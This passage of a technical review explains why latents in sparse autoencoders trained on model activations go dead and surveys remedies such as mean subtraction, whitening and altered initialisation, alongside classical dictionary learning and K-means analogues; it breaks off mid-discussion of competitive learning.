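# Dead Latents in Sparse Autoencoders and the Lessons of Classical Sparse Coding

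## Dictionaries, sparse codes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that single directions will match concepts a person can name. Many directions can end up doing nothing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the directions, respectively, stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens (words and word pieces).

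The larger dictionaries still had more working directions. Those percentages leave roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million, so the last eightfold increase in dictionary size produced about a fourfold increase in working directions. The dead directions used memory and computation without describing anything.

Sparse autoencoders descend from dictionary learning, a set of methods from neuroscience and signal processing that also had trouble with unused dictionary entries.

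### The dictionary learning problem

Start with $N$ signals, each a list of $n$ numbers: the pixels of an image patch, say, or the activations at one layer of a language model. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $Y$. The dictionary $D$ is another matrix, whose columns $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are directions of length one called atoms. Each signal $y_i$ gets a sparse code $x_i$, a list of $m$ weights that are nearly all zero, and the codes together form the matrix $X$. The problem is to choose the dictionary and the codes so that $DX$ comes as close as possible to $Y$:

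$$\min_{D,\,X}\ \lVert Y-DX\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert d_j\rVert_2=1,\quad \lVert x_i\rVert_0\le k .$$

The first expression is the sum of all squared errors. The symbol $\lVert x_i\rVert_0$ denotes the number of nonzero weights in the code $x_i$, which can be at most $k$, the sparsity level. Usually $m$ is larger than $n$, so the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the signals have dimensions.

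The unit-length condition removes an ambiguity, since doubling an atom and halving its weights leaves $DX$ unchanged. It also removes one reason an atom might sit idle. Aharon, Elad and colleagues (2006) point out in *K-SVD* that when a method penalises large weights, short atoms tend to be under-used because they need larger weights than long ones.

Finding the best code is NP-hard even for a fixed dictionary, so practical methods use approximations and alternate between two steps. The coding step holds $D$ fixed and looks for a good sparse code for each signal. A common choice is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom most aligned with the unexplained part of the signal, refits the weights of all atoms picked so far, and repeats until it has $k$ atoms. The dictionary update holds the codes fixed, or at least the positions of their zeros, and adjusts the atoms to reduce the error.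 If both steps succeed, the error never rises, but the process may stop at a local optimum.

A small example has three atoms in the plane, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and one signal, $y=(1,2)$. With $k=1$, the best atom is the one with the largest inner product with the signal. The inner products are 1, 2 and 2.2, so the code is $(0,0,2.2)$. The reconstruction is $(1.32,\,1.76)$, which leaves a residual of $(-0.32,\,0.24)$ and a squared error of 0.16. Using $d_2$ alone would leave a squared error of 1, and using $d_1$ alone would leave 4.

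With $k=2$, any pair of these atoms can reproduce the signal exactly, as $d_1+2d_2$, $2.5\,d_3-0.5\,d_1$ or $1.67\,d_3+0.67\,d_2$ (rounded). The sparsity limit no longer determines a unique code, because any two of these atoms can be combined to reach any point in the plane. Sparse codes carry information about the signal only when $k$ is well below the number of dimensions.

The dictionary update starts from the $k=1$ code. Turning $d_3$ to point at the signal, to about $(0.45,\,0.89)$, and raising its weight to 2.24 brings the error to zero. The other two atoms have zero weight, so moving them would not change the error, and the update leaves them where they are. With thousands of signals, the update also leaves alone any atom that no code uses, and the next coding step may well leave it unused again.

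### From natural images to language models

The first well-known demonstration came from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions, their term for atoms, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. They minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on codes that spread their activity over many atoms. The atoms started as random noise. After about 400,000 image presentations, most had become localised, oriented edge detectors, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. In tests on artificial images built from known sparse components, the method recovered those components.

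Their update moved the dictionary a small step at a time. Engan (2000), in a doctoral thesis on signal compression, developed the method of optimal directions, which computes the best dictionary for the current codes in one step, $D = YX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$, and then rescales the atoms to length one. This formula fails if an atom is unused, because that atom's row in $X$ is all zeros and $XX^{\top}$ has no inverse.

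K-SVD, which Aharon and colleagues published in 2006, updates one atom at a time together with its weights. It takes the signals that use the atom and computes the error they would have without it. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best explains that error, and replaces the atom with that direction. With one atom per signal and every weight fixed at 1, the procedure reduces to the clustering algorithm K-means. The method also includes a rule for replacing an under-used atom with a poorly represented signal.

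Sparse autoencoders for language models became prominent in 2023, after earlier experiments with dictionary learning on transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied them to two small open models from the Pythia family. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They had tried several classical methods but preferred an autoencoder because it can handle very large datasets and because its encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the model itself, whereas an iterative solver might find structure that the model cannot access.

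### Superposition

The argument for a dictionary much larger than the layer depends on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, a layer with 512 neurons could represent more than 512 features. Here, "feature" means a direction or concept that the model itself uses. Many papers also use the word for the autoencoder's units, which we call latents.

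A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ directions at right angles. If the directions need only be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

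Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour. The two directions farther away register negative values, which a simple threshold at zero removes. If features are rare, two are seldom active at the same time and the interference stays small, but the readout still has to filter it out. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them.

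Elhage and colleagues worked with synthetic data and were cautious about how far their results apply to real networks. Language-model results from 2023 supported the general picture, but Bricken and colleagues found that related features clump together, whereas the toy models had suggested even spacing.

### The sparse autoencoder

Classical methods run a search for every signal. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through an encoder. In the notation used so far, with $y$ for the activation vector and $x$ for its code (most papers on autoencoders write $x$ for the activation vector), it computes

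$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(y-b)+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad x=\sigma(p),\qquad \hat y = Dx+b .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and the decoder matrix $D$ has one column per latent, which is that latent's atom. The vector $p$ holds the pre-activations, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $p$ to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2$. The main designs differ in $\sigma$ and in any terms they add to the loss.

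Bricken, Cunningham, Templeton and their colleagues all used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added a penalty $\lambda\sum_i x_i$ on the sum of the weights. Templeton and colleagues also multiplied each term by the length of its atom, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms. This L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it shrinks every active weight, including those that should be large.

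*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the user sets the sparsity level directly by choosing $k$ instead of tuning $\lambda$.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU for this purpose in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, leaving pre-activations above the threshold unchanged and setting those below it to zero. The penalty, $\lambda\lVert x\rVert_0$, depends on how many latents are active, regardless of their size. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for learning the threshold, so training uses an approximate gradient when a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU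 reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity.

The three atoms from before show the difference. If the encoder takes inner products, then $p=(1,\,2,\,2.2)$. Plain ReLU leaves all three latents active, and the reconstruction overshoots to $(2.32,\,3.76)$. Lowering every offset by 2.1 sets the first two latents to zero but leaves the third with a weight of only 0.1. A JumpReLU threshold of 2.1, or TopK with $k=1$, gives $(0,0,2.2)$, the same code that the search found.

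### No gradient for an inactive latent

Training works by gradient descent: it nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. Write $r=y-\hat y$ for the residual, $d_i$ for the atom of latent $i$ and $w_i$ for its row of the encoder. The gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert^2}{\partial d_i}=-2\,x_i\,r,\qquad \frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert^2}{\partial w_i}=-2\,(d_i\cdot r)\,\sigma'(p_i)\,(y-b).$$

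If the latent is inactive, its weight $x_i$ is zero, so the gradient for its atom is zero. Its output also stays at zero when $p_i$ changes slightly, so $\sigma'(p_i)=0$ and the gradient for its encoder row is also zero. In the worked example, the residual $(-0.32,\,0.24)$ has a positive inner product with $d_2$, so some weight on $d_2$ would reduce the error. But the encoder row receives no gradient that would add this weight, because $\sigma'$ is zero. The L1 penalty does not help, because its gradient contains the same factor.

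On a single token this is harmless, even desirable, because a latent for Arabic script does not need updates from English prose. It becomes a problem when a latent is inactive on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The pre-activation may be negative on every input, so that ReLU always sets it to zero, or it may be positive but never large enough to rank among the top $k$. In both cases the latent's own weights stop changing. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the shared offset $b$ or how strongly competing latents activate, or if the training procedure intervenes.

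### Dead, ultra-low-frequency and alive latents

A latent is dead if it does not activate on any of a stated number of tokens, and alive if it activates on at least one of them. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens, Gao and colleagues adopted their definition, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still counts over the last 10 million activations.

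Some latents fall between the two, in a group that Bricken and colleagues named the ultralow density cluster. They measured the share of tokens on which each latent fires, and in many of their dictionaries the distribution had two peaks, one near 1 token in 100,000 and another near 1 in 10 million. A human reader could make sense of almost all latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the ultralow density cluster. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own work, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents shared one encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. A dictionary can therefore have no dead latents and still waste most of its capacity.

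The count also depends on the window, because a short window can mislabel a working latent as dead if its concept is rare. If a latent fires on average once in 10 million tokens and its firings are independent, it has about a 37% chance of staying silent through a given 10 million tokens and so counting as dead. The chance is about 90% over 1 million tokens and about 1 in 22,000 over 100 million. Long silences are even more likely in real text, because a rare topic tends to fill one document and then disappear. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found that latents counted as dead over 1 million samples did fire occasionally, but much less often than the window could register.

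Researchers use different windows to decide whether a latent is dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) counts optimiser steps instead of tokens. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, calls a latent dead if it fires on neither the training documents nor the training queries. By that measure, 29% of 9,216 latents were dead at $k=64$ and 4% at $k=256$, so the percentage also depends on the sparsity level. Percentages from different papers are comparable only when the window, dictionary size and sparsity level are similar.

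Even with that allowance, the reported share of dead latents varies widely. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% with them in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but for many protein and vision models, even their best settings left most latents dead.

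## Why latents die, and fixes that remove the cause

A latent that never activates receives no gradient, so it stays dead. Researchers have traced the initial inactivity to the sparsity penalty, to a large average activation shared by all tokens, and to activations that vary mainly in a few directions. For each cause, a change to the training set-up keeps many latents alive from the start, so fewer need reviving.

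### The sparsity penalty

An L1 penalty pushes down the pre-activation of every active latent, useful or not. For an active latent $i$, the derivative of the full loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\Big(\lVert r\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j x_j\Big)=-2\,d_i\cdot r+\lambda .$$

Gradient descent raises $p_i$ if $d_i\cdot r$ is greater than $\lambda/2$ and lowers it if $d_i\cdot r$ is less. In the earlier worked example, the unused atom $d_2$ has an inner product of 0.24 with the residual. If its latent had been slightly active, any $\lambda$ above 0.48 would have pushed the latent back towards zero, even though the atom was useful.

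Atoms usually start random, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random atom is nearly orthogonal to almost any residual. The reconstruction term is then close to zero and as likely to push the latent down as up, while the penalty always pushes it down. Unless the atom soon turns towards a useful direction, the latent may become inactive on every token.

In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan use this idea to explain the ultralow density cluster of rarely firing latents, and why those latents shared an encoder direction in Nanda's replication. The latents' atoms looked random, yet training again from a different random seed produced the same encoder direction. This suggested that the direction reflected a real property of the language model, but Nanda could not find what it represented.

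Templeton, Batson and Henighan found that the direction puts almost all its weight on a few neurons that activate weakly across the whole dataset. Frequent latents put similar weight on those neurons, but they also put much more weight on other neurons than the rare latents do. The proposed explanation is that the rare latents never learned a useful atom, so each time one fired, the gradient made its activation smaller and its weights on the other neurons shrank towards zero.

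The weights on the weakly active neurons survived because these autoencoders subtract the offset $b$ from the activations before encoding them. After the subtraction, each of those neurons supplies nearly the same nonzero number on every token. A weight of the opposite sign therefore lowers the pre-activation by a constant amount, just as a more negative encoder offset would. Training lowers the activation through both the weights and the encoder offset. This would also explain why the direction recurs across seeds, because it depends on which neurons are weakly active, and those are the same in every run.

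The team confirmed some implications on larger models, but asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Simon and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the penalty can kill latents. They trained ReLU autoencoders on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, after centring the activations so that the latents started out alive. At the strongest of four penalties, about 80% of the latents died during training. Simon and colleagues also report that too high a learning rate can kill latents by making them overshoot early in training and collapse to zero.

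Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Aligned Training* that training silences latents because this is an easy way to lower the penalty. Their remedy concerns the alignment score, which is the inner product $w_i\cdot d_i$ between a latent's encoder row and its atom. If the score is 1 and the input is just the atom at strength $a$, the encoder row gives exactly $a$. In ordinary autoencoders, many latents score near 1, but a substantial group scores near 0. Latents with low scores were less likely to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder (correlation 0.65).

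Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. Instead of learning the encoder row directly, it learns a free vector $v_i$ and computes

$$w_i=v_i+\frac{1-v_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i .$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_i$ gives 1 for any $v_i$. In standard ReLU autoencoders for the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, roughly 20% of the 4,000 or so latents were dead. With aligned training, the share fell to near zero without any revival step, and reconstruction improved.

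The constraint does not guarantee this result, because it leaves the encoder offset free, and a negative enough offset could still keep a latent from activating. Aligned training also reduced deaths in TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, so countering that penalty cannot be the only way it helps.

### A large activation mean

Dead latents in TopK autoencoders need another explanation. Simon and colleagues used identical settings on two models and found that almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the layers with the most dead latents, most latents were dead before the first training step.

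The activations of those layers contain a few dimensions with large, nearly constant values. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on the large dimension adds 10 to a latent's pre-activation on every token, so the latent always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the latent never fires.

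The same thing happens when the offset is spread over many dimensions. Write $\mu$ for the mean activation vector. The autoencoder's own offsets start at zero, so the initial pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$p_i=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(y-\mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the token. To compare their sizes, Simon and colleagues define

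$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert},$$

where $s$ lists the standard deviation of each activation dimension. From $\gamma$ they derive the share of latents that should start out dead.

Because encoder rows start as random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, the shifts roughly follow a normal distribution across latents, with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt n$. The signals have a typical standard deviation of $\lVert s\rVert/\sqrt n$. Over $N$ tokens, a latent's largest signal is typically about $C$ standard deviations, with $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For 100,000 tokens, $C=4.26$.

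A latent is dead by ReLU if even its largest signal cannot lift it above zero, which happens when its shift is below $-C\lVert s\rVert/\sqrt n$. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $n$ and gives

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest of $m$ pre-activations on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents with the largest shifts win on almost every token, so the bar is roughly the level that only a fraction $k/m$ of the shifts exceed. That level lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/m)$ standard deviations above the average shift, and the formula becomes

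$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=10$, $k=64$ and $m=8{,}192$, we get $C/\gamma=0.426$ and $t_k=2.42$. The first formula gives $\Phi(-0.426)$, or about 34% dead by ReLU. The second gives $\Phi(1.994)$, or about 98% dead by TopK, so about 190 of the 8,192 latents would start out alive. The 98% includes the 34%, because a latent that never rises above zero also never makes the top 64.

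| $\gamma$ | Predicted dead by ReLU | Predicted dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 98.9% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

With ReLU, the share of dead latents levels off at 50% because a random encoder row is as likely to point toward the mean as away from it. With TopK, it levels off at $1-k/m$, where the same $k=64$ latents are selected on every token.

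Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data, where they could set $\gamma$. Deaths rose steadily with $\gamma$, whether they varied it through the mean or the spread. They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, without any fitting to the data.

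A few tokens with very large activations inflate the standard deviation and hide the offset, so the researchers rescaled every token to a common size before computing $\gamma$. Without rescaling, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61. The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths when signals have heavy tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signals reached about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to keep alive some latents that the formula predicts will die.

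These results concern the start of training, and dictionaries trained on language models recover well from a bad start. Before training, 33% of the latents were dead at one layer of GPT-2 and 68% at one layer of the text encoder ModernBERT, but every language model in the study could end up with no dead latents. The worst cases are biology and vision models. However, these language models are small and their dictionaries had 8,192 latents, so the result does not explain the many dead latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

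### Fast and slow recovery

The autoencoder subtracts the offset $b$ from every activation, so training can in principle remove the shift by moving $b$ to the mean. On synthetic data with $\gamma$ up to 5, $b$ covered about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma=20$, it covered only about 90% after 2 million steps. At $\gamma \geq 30$, it covered 50% to 70%, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead.

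Latents that were dead by TopK recovered much sooner than latents that were dead by ReLU. At $\gamma=20$, the TopK-dead latents recovered within about 200,000 steps, even when Simon and colleagues froze $b$. The latents that point along the mean fire on every token, and early in training their activations grow as they learn to reconstruct the mean. Once they have learned it, their activations shrink, which lowers the threshold for entering the top $k$ and lets other latents in. A lower threshold doesn't help a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, and no such latent ever recovered with $b$ frozen.

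The falling activations also kill some previously active latents, which sink below zero on every token. At $\gamma=20$, about half as many latents newly died by ReLU as escaped death by TopK. At $\gamma=30$ the two numbers were about equal, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed, even though many latents had switched between alive and dead.

The offset $b$ learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so latents can adapt quickly to a large constant value, but an offset's gradient has no such factor. And once the latents have learned to reconstruct the mean, little error remains to change $b$. When the researchers trained $b$ alone at $\gamma=20$, it reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, but it reached only 87% after a million steps when they trained the latents alongside it.

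The length of the mean vector therefore affects how many dead latents recover, even when $\gamma$ is the same. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean vector is about 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83% of ESM3's.

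This also limits the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual. The loss applies ReLU first, so latents with negative pre-activations still get no gradient, and it did little for latents that started that way. It also did not make $b$ learn faster. Much of its benefit in these experiments came from preventing new deaths by ReLU. It kept latents whose pre-activations were positive but outranked by others from dropping below zero as the activations fell. It prevented almost all of these deaths up to about $\gamma=20$, but almost none at $\gamma=30$.

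### Subtracting the mean

The simplest remedy is to set $b$ to the mean before training starts, which makes the shift zero for every latent. With this change, fewer than 5% of AlphaFold3's latents started out dead, instead of 98%, and almost none of ESM3's did, instead of 83%. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% after training with the auxiliary loss. With the mean subtracted, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

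Keeping latents alive helps only if they learn something useful. Simon and colleagues checked this on ESM3 with 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the fraction of the latent's detections that are correct with the fraction of true cases it detects.

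| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts recovered, mean left in | Concepts recovered, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A dictionary of 2,048 latents recovered 100 concepts with the mean subtracted, while a dictionary four times larger recovered 73 without subtraction. Quadrupling the dictionary without subtracting the mean added only 12 concepts. The 187 concepts are a favourable sample, because the researchers chose them from 833 for having at least moderate results with a related protein model. The test therefore provides little evidence about the hardest concepts, but it does show that preventing deaths can improve coverage, at least in a protein model.

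The gain from centring depends on $\gamma$. GPT-2 and the Pythia models have low $\gamma$, and centring made little difference to their final results. This may be why practice has varied so much. Bricken and colleagues started the offset at the mean, later Anthropic work left this step out, and Gao and colleagues kept it, saying only that it helps training.

The ordinary mean can be a bad choice of centre. In 4 of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pull it far from most tokens. At one ModernBERT layer, 55% of latents started dead without centring, 89% after subtracting the ordinary mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A few extreme tokens barely move the geometric median, so Simon and colleagues recommend it as the default.

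Classical dictionary learning had already handled the mean separately. When Aharon and colleagues trained K-SVD on 8-by-8-pixel patches of face images, they reserved one of the 441 atoms for a constant value in every pixel. They included this atom in every code and never updated it, so the other 440 atoms kept a mean of zero and did not have to represent brightness. This approach is more flexible than subtracting a mean, because each patch gets its own weight on the constant atom, whereas an autoencoder subtracts the same vector from every token.

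*Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) extends the idea from one shared direction to several. Its algorithm first estimates a low-rank component, a small set of directions that the signals have in common, and removes that component's contribution when it updates the atoms. After each update, it projects the atoms to keep them orthogonal to the shared directions, so no atom has to represent what nearly every signal contains.

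### Activations that vary in few directions

Latents can also die when the mean is zero, if the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Effective rank is a common measure of how evenly the variation is spread across directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) computes it by scaling the singular values of the centred activations to sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy. The singular values measure how much the activations vary along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is $n$ if the activations vary equally in all $n$ directions, and 1 if they vary in only one.

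Attention layers move information between tokens. In several families of language models, their outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimension. The figure was about 90% for the outputs of MLPs, the other main type of layer, and for the residual stream, the running total to which both types add their outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the matrix that combines the attention heads, because this matrix shrinks some directions much more than others.

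They then trained TopK autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents, the shares of dead latents were:

| Activations | Effective rank | $k=32$ | $k=64$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
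| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had far more dead latents in every comparison within a layer. But effective rank does not explain all the variation. At $k=32$, the residual stream had 46% dead latents at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks were almost the same. The number of latents allowed to fire, $k$, also matters. At layer 15, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cut the share of dead latents for attention outputs from 80% to 26%.

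Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting weights. It subtracts the mean from a sample of activations and finds the directions in which they vary most, usually keeping the top 768 of the 4,096. It then draws random atoms, projects them onto those directions, and copies each atom into the corresponding encoder row. Training then proceeds as usual and can move the atoms anywhere.

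On layer 15's attention output, with $k=50$ and 32,768 latents, an average of about 16,100 latents died under ordinary training, 55 with the auxiliary loss and 4 with the new initialisation. The new initialisation also gave the lowest reconstruction error. Projecting onto random directions made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number.

At 1 million latents, ordinary TopK training left 87% dead. Active subspace initialisation alone still left more dead than the auxiliary loss did, but it had lower reconstruction error, which suggests that many of the latents kept alive by the auxiliary loss contributed little to reconstruction.

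Adding the SparseAdam optimiser brought the share of dead latents below 1% and gave the lowest error of all. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients. A latent's averages go stale while it is inactive, and when it next fires they can produce an oversized update that makes it inactive again. SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and averages only when its gradient is nonzero.

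The extra latents do not seem to have lowered quality. In a blind rating of randomly chosen latents, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how consistently each latent responded to one concept, though the sample was small. However, the method brought little benefit on the residual stream. It also failed when training began with many active latents per token and gradually reduced the number, a schedule that some teams use. During the early phase, the atoms drifted away from the directions in which the method had placed them.

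Wang and colleagues leave open whether low effective rank causes latents to die. Simon and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can, from the DNA model Evo1. Four of its 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by variance) carry 99% of the variance. Subtracting the mean cut the initial share of dead latents from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training.

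These latents had no negative shift, but they still missed the top $k$ because their encoder rows pointed away from the few strong directions, so their pre-activations hardly varied. Latents that point along the strong directions reach higher values on almost every token. When Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across directions, the number of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero before the directions were fully equal. Active subspace initialisation helped on Evo1 only when it kept one or two directions, which confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane.

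In Simon and colleagues' survey of layers, subtracting the mean was enough unless the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimension. Attention outputs are far above that level, even allowing for the survey's use of squared singular values, which gives lower figures. Low rank may therefore not fully explain the deaths in Llama's attention outputs. Wang and colleagues started both offsets at zero and did not subtract the mean during training, so a large mean could have contributed. Their initialisation would have reduced that effect, though, because it removes any overlap between the encoder rows and the parts of the mean outside the chosen directions. Repeating the comparison with centred activations would help separate the two causes.

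Simon and colleagues recommend whitening for the layers where centring is not enough. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening removed all initial deaths in every model they tested, including Evo1. Rescaling the original dimensions to equal variance left 49% of latents dead on Evo1, because this does not remove the correlations between dimensions.

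Whitening has been standard in sparse coding since Olshausen and Field's work on natural images. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) gives a reason for whitening that is unrelated to dead latents. In a two-dimensional simulation with correlated data, the dictionary that gave the sparsest codes was not the true one, but after whitening, the sparsest codes came from dictionaries close to it.

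They also tested whitening on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained the autoencoder on whitened activations, but reversed the whitening on its output before measuring the error against the original activations. The accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent to detect a concept rose from about 76% to 81% with ReLU, and from 75% to 81% with TopK. Reconstruction became slightly worse: the share of variance explained fell from 81% to 77% with ReLU, and from 84% to 79% with TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that some of the weak directions contain only noise, and that whitening leads the dictionary to use part of its capacity on them.

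## How classical methods replaced unused atoms

Centring, whitening and better starting weights keep many latents in use from the beginning. Classical dictionary learning relied more on replacing atoms after they fell out of use. This practice is older than dictionary learning, because clustering algorithms have the same problem.

### Empty clusters

Vector quantisation compresses data by replacing each signal with the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of representative vectors. It is the extreme case of sparse coding, in which each signal uses one atom with a weight of 1. *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design* (Linde, Buzo and Gray, 1980) builds the codebook as K-means does, by alternately assigning every training signal to its nearest entry and moving each entry to the mean of the signals assigned to it.

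If a codebook entry is not the nearest one to any signal, it has no mean to move to. Linde and colleagues listed several remedies: delete the entry and continue with a smaller codebook, leave it where it was, move it into another cluster, or rerun the algorithm from a different start. They did not compare them, because empty clusters caused no problems in their examples.

One of their methods for choosing the initial codebook makes unused entries less likely. It starts with a single entry, the mean of all the signals, and splits it into two copies shifted slightly in opposite directions. It runs the algorithm on those two, then repeats the process to get four entries, then eight, and so on. Each new entry starts beside one that already represents many signals, so it is likely to represent some of them. The lecture slides *VQ Advantages and Design* use a similar idea to replace an unused entry,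 placing the new one at random inside the cluster with the most signals.

K-means produces empty or tiny clusters more often as the number of dimensions and clusters grows. Bennett, Bradley and Demiriz (2000), in *Constrained K-Means Clustering*, often saw such clusters in data with more than 10 dimensions when they asked for more than 20 clusters. To prevent this, they required every cluster to contain a minimum number of signals.

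Researchers on competitive learning, a neural-network relative of K-means, tried to prevent the problem by handicapping the winners. In these networks, the unit closest to an input wins it and moves a little towards it, so a unit that never wins never moves. Rumelhart and Zipser had suggested in 1985 that losing units should also move, but much more slowly, or that each unit should have a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, developed the second idea. He kept a running estimate $p_i$ of how often each of the $N$ units was closest to the input, and subtracted a head start from the unit's squared distance:

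$$h_i=C\left(\frac1N-p_i\right).$$

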